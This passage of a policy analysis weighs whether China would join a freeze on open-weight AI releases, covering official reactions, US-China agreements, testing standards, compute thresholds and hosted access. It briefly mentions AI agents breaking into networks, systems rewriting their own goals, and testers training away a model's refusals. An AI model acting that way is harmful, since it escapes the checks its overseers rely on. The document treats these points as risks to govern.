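Foreign bans could force users to give up Chinese models they already have, which a freeze on new releases would not do. If the United States barred Chinese models from federal contracts and critical infrastructure, as two House committees recommend, contractors might have to remove their copies of Qwen. Alibaba could still release new models to developers in Kampala or Jakarta, which a freeze would prevent. If the American ban came first, Chinese companies would lose less American business from a later freeze, but the freeze would weaken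 Beijing's offer to developing countries just as much.

A worldwide freeze would probably do Beijing less political damage than closing its models alone. If MOFCOM stopped issuing licences, foreign developers would blame China, and officials would have to explain why Xi's call for openness no longer applied. American companies could offer their own open models to the disappointed users. Under an international agreement, American releases would stop on the same day, and Beijing could present the closure as a safety measure that every major power had accepted.

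## How Chinese officials and experts have answered calls to slow down

Beijing could present an agreed freeze on open releases as a shared safety measure, but so far it has rejected even slowing down. In the autumn of 2026, Chinese officials and experts gave several reasons for refusing, and hardly any of them mentioned open models.

### Who said what

Amodei's call to pace AI development came out on Saturday, September 12, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon agreed. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson, responded on Monday. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), Guo said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition served no one's interest, and called for the "open and inclusive development of AI". Chinese diplomats also use "open" for trade and membership of organisations, so the phrase does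 not necessarily refer to published weights.

Guo was more conciliatory when a reporter raised the subject again on Tuesday. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo said that China takes the risks seriously and wants safeguards strengthened promptly so that AI does not get out of control. But Guo added that no single country or company could find a solution alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. Guo also pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, which the authorities had released the day before.

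The sharper replies came from people who do not speak for the government. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times on September 16, presents the views of three experts, who all thought the American debate was about holding China back. The argument resumed on December 2 at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said there that "development is paramount" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). His committee seat gives the remark some weight, but it is one adviser's opinion. Xinhua covered the forum's opening speeches but not the dispute.

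| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Standing | Main point | Open models named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 14 and 15 | Guo Jiakun | Foreign ministry spokesperson | Alarm and rivalry disrupt governance; all countries should make the rules | No |
| Mid-September | Shengyu Liu | Engineer at DeepSeek, on social media | Everyone should have the best AI in an open and cheap form | Yes |
| September 16 | Ma Jihua | Telecom industry expert | American companies want their rivals to slow down | No |
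| September 16 | Li Yong | Researcher at a trade association | Companies are protecting their investments | No |
| September 16 | Zhou Mi | Researcher at an academy under the commerce ministry | Zero-sum thinking splits the supply chain | No |
| December 2 | Gao Wen | Laboratory director and government adviser | Development comes first | No |
| December 2 | Gong Ke | Head of an AI strategy institute | Evidence and markets should set the pace | No |
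| December 2 | Xue Lan | Dean at Tsinghua University, moderator | Developers may not foresee when a model will cross its limits | No |

Only one of these eight people, Liu, defended open release, and he works for a company that depends on it. He wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make frontier AI available to everyone, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article. The Global Times piece mentions open weights only in a quotation from the American bank JPMorgan about how close Kimi K3 had come to the best American models. The Hong Kong speakers' remarks come from press summaries, which may have left out a mention of open models.

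In September, Chinese officials did not argue that a slowdown would take free models away from poor countries. State media had been much keener to discuss free models in August, when *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), also in Global Times, used the free release of Kimi K3 as its first example of what China contributes. Foreign journalists also bring up China's openness. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) contrasts Western talk of restraint with a China that is "open by default".

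Chinese officials may have had no need to defend open release. Amodei had proposed slower training and explicitly opposed a ban on open weights, so nothing in the American calls threatened Kimi or Qwen. The officials' silence is therefore poor evidence that Beijing cares little about open release. The commerce ministry's draft export rules are a better guide, because officials there had to choose between control and publication, and they exempted publication.

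### The reasons behind the refusals

The most common complaint was that calls to slow down were a way to contain China, and Amodei's essay gave it some support. In it he asked the world to slow down, but he also asked Washington to tighten chip controls and crack down on Chinese companies that train on American models' answers. Someone in Beijing could reasonably read that as a request for China to fall further behind. Ma went further and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". By December Amodei and Altman had both said that they had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. Their statements cast doubt on Ma's prediction, though outsiders have only their word for the slowdown.

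Gao's objection is narrower than "development is paramount" suggests, since he would restrict systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's latest essay proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. Both men worry about much the same thing, and a rule against it would not affect most open releases. But the rule would have to cover publishing any model that could do this, because nobody could supervise all the copies.

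None of them rejected safety as a goal. Gong wanted companies to be required to report incidents, and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict rules have not stopped innovation. Xue's warning about unforeseen capabilities is an argument for caution that many advocates of a pause would accept. The same week that Guo spoke, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for more government oversight because he saw AI as a direct threat to the Communist Party's control.

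Sharing with poorer countries came up only in general phrases about AI "for all". Gong had discussed it at length in a July interview with Lin and Chen (2026), *From digital to embodied intelligence*, about closing the world's "intelligence gaps". In the reports from Hong Kong, he argued from evidence and markets instead.

The Chinese scholars who favour limits on open models, such as Chen Bing and Huang Li, want Beijing to set those limits. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told the American press that China does not need American permission to speed up or slow down. An international pause would therefore have to overcome suspicion of its proposers, even among people who agree with some of its contents.

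### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The September meeting produced two agreements on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither item mentions open weights or the pace of development. The White House published much the same terms but called the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other.

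Open models make that question harder. If one of OpenAI's agents breaks into a Chinese network, OpenAI can check its records and the US government can pass on the findings. If a gang in a third country does the same with a downloaded copy of Moonshot's Kimi, Moonshot has no records and the Chinese government may know less than the victim. Gong suggested in Hong Kong that the two governments start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident.

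On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This testing matters most for open models, because developers can still correct closed ones after launch. It is unclear whether the exchange has happened. Kanchwala, citing the South China Morning Post, writes that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and that the status of both the dialogue and the channel is uncertain.

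After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in Lima in November 2024 that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026)). In Shenzhen, the United States, China and Russia also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026) reports no new arms-control agreement.

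None of this restricts what a company may train or publish, and Washington is an obstacle to a slowdown as well as Beijing. At the same summit, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The leaders may have discussed open models in private. American media reported before the May summit that the misuse of open-source tools by criminals and other non-state groups was one of three AI topics on the agenda, but neither government confirmed it. In public, the two governments have come closest to a common position through the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), to which both countries belong. At a meeting in Chengdu on July 24, APEC (2026) encouraged its members to support open-source models and projects that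 use strong safeguards, while respecting security, data protection and intellectual property. Both governments endorsed this conditional support for open release, though the statement is not binding and does not define "strong safeguards".

### Joint safety rules for open weights

In June 2026 The Wire China published a proposal for working out such conditions by Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist. They want American and Chinese experts to meet regularly in a technical working group, advised by the leading developers in each country. If that went well, the group could write shared standards for high-risk open models and later agree on capabilities that no model, open or closed, should have.

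Loke and Casper argue that open weights are a good place to start because neither side has to trust the other. Researchers anywhere can download a published model and test it against the standard. Both countries have separately begun such testing. CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has examined 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks.

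The method is better at detecting breaches than preventing them. Suppose the standard barred any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. An American laboratory could download a new Kimi model, train away its refusals and discover within days that it failed, but by then thousands of people might have copies. Foreign testers could stop the release only if they had the weights in advance, which raises the problem of trust again. One compromise would be for each government to test its own companies' models before publication and for the other to repeat the tests afterwards. The repeat tests would catch a government that had passed a dangerous model, but only after people could have used it to do harm.

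China would lose almost nothing under these rules. Small models would pass the tests easily, and developers could still release large ones if they removed the most dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro. The remaining risk would come from dangerous capabilities that the tests miss or that users add through further training. Loke and Casper also admit that either side might be tempted to use safety standards against the other, and the ideological test proposed in Just Security shows how that could happen.

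### An exception for smaller models

A pause could instead let companies publish any model trained with less than a set amount of compute. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP, for example, would allow the Qwen 3 models on which Sunflower and SEA-LION are built. China would then lose little beyond some of its big launches.

Compliance with a limit on training compute is hard to check. Anyone who has a model's weights can count them, but they can't tell from the file how much text the developer trained the model on. Kimi K3 would be just under 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot trained it on as much text as K2, and over the limit with slightly more, so outsiders would have to trust the company or inspect its data centres. A limit on the number of weights would be easy to check from the file, but it would be a worse measure of danger because developers can make a small model much stronger by training it for longer.

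A fixed threshold would also allow more capable models over time. If better methods keep cutting the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP two years from now would match one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP today, close to the 10^26 FLOP at which China's draft export rules begin to apply. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, negotiators would have to cut the limit to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two.

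Such cuts would hurt China less than one might expect from the figures. A model trained at the lower limit with newer methods would be about as good as the ones people use now, so Sunbird could still get a new base model, though not a better one. But if negotiators failed to agree on each cut, which seems likely given how rarely the two governments settle anything technical, the exception would gradually let through the models that the pause was meant to stop.

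### Access through an international body

Governments could also stop the publication of model weights and give developing countries supervised access to strong models through an international organisation. WAICO is an obvious candidate because its treaty already provides for matching members' needs with supply.

A minimal service would be affordable. Renting the ten chips that a compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro needs would cost $40 an hour in total, or about $350,000 a year. One such machine for each of WAICO's 38 members would cost $13.3 million a year. Each machine could serve an office or a small agency but not a country, so real public services would cost many times more, and staff and electricity would be extra costs.

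A hosted service might be a better diplomatic tool for Beijing than open weights, because Beijing could choose who got access and on what terms. Developers such as Sunbird would lose most. Sunbird needs weights it can retrain and run offline. A hosted service could retrain the model for Sunbird, but Sunbird would have to send its recordings and translations abroad and would lose the service if relations worsened.

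The safety gain is larger than under the other two bargains because the operator can watch for misuse, repair faults and withdraw a dangerous model. That gain depends on keeping the weights in few places. If every member insisted on keeping a copy in its own ministry, thieves would have 38 targets. Breaches of the ban on publication would be easy to detect, but private transfers of weights between friendly governments could go unnoticed.

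### A deal under trade pressure

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) assumes that China will never accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

The premise is plausible, and it gives negotiators a reason to leave open releases out of the deal. A cap on training would keep China slightly behind in general ability, but its companies would still lead in open models and could advertise that lead with every release. Adding a release freeze would also halt the contest that China is winning, so Washington would presumably need a much bigger threat to get one.

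Trade pressure would confirm what Ma and Li already believe about American motives, and China can retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths. Washington is also using some of its leverage for other purposes. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres overseas, and nothing in Bessent's account suggests that it asked for a slowdown in return. Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips. Threatening to withhold H200s would therefore give Washington little leverage, although a broader threat to Chinese exports would give it much more.

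The threat of a tariff punishes a breach only after someone has found it, so it would work reasonably well against forbidden releases, which are public, but badly against secret training runs. Even after a breach was found, a tariff could not recall a released model. Doubts about Beijing's good faith make these weaknesses more serious. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a former State Department arms-control expert judges that the Chinese government has little willingness to make robust commitments on AI safety or to keep them. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes a gentler approach, in which the two sides would first define the most urgent dangers and share research. At least at first, this would not limit China's open releases.

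### If both powers closed access

Predictions of how developing countries would react are largely guesswork. Most of their citizens would notice nothing for a year or two. The complaints would come from developers, from ministries planning their own systems, and from diplomats who object to two countries deciding the matter for everyone.

American diplomacy has made that last complaint more likely. Hajdari reports that in July Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to counter talk of an American "kill switch" and to describe attempts to build rival AI systems from scratch as a waste of time and resources. If Washington then helped end open releases, governments that had taken this advice would have good reason to feel cheated. Governments that had relied on Xi's promise of public goods might feel much the same about Beijing.

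The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that such a bargain can still attract wide support. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Nearly every country joined, though many still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their commitment to disarmament, and India stayed out and built a bomb. A release freeze that offered nothing in return would be harder to win support for. India also wants its own AI models, and France's Mistral and the Swiss developers of Apertus could keep publishing theirs unless their governments joined the freeze, which would give developers in Kampala and Jakarta an alternative to Chinese models.

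Some governments might welcome an end to China's open releases. Poorer countries often have weak defences against hacking, and a finance ministry that has lost its records to an attacker using a downloaded model may care more about preventing another attack than about getting a better Qwen. If WAICO was running by then, China would learn its partners' views fairly quickly. The other members could pass a resolution asking Beijing to resume open releases, even if China voted against it.
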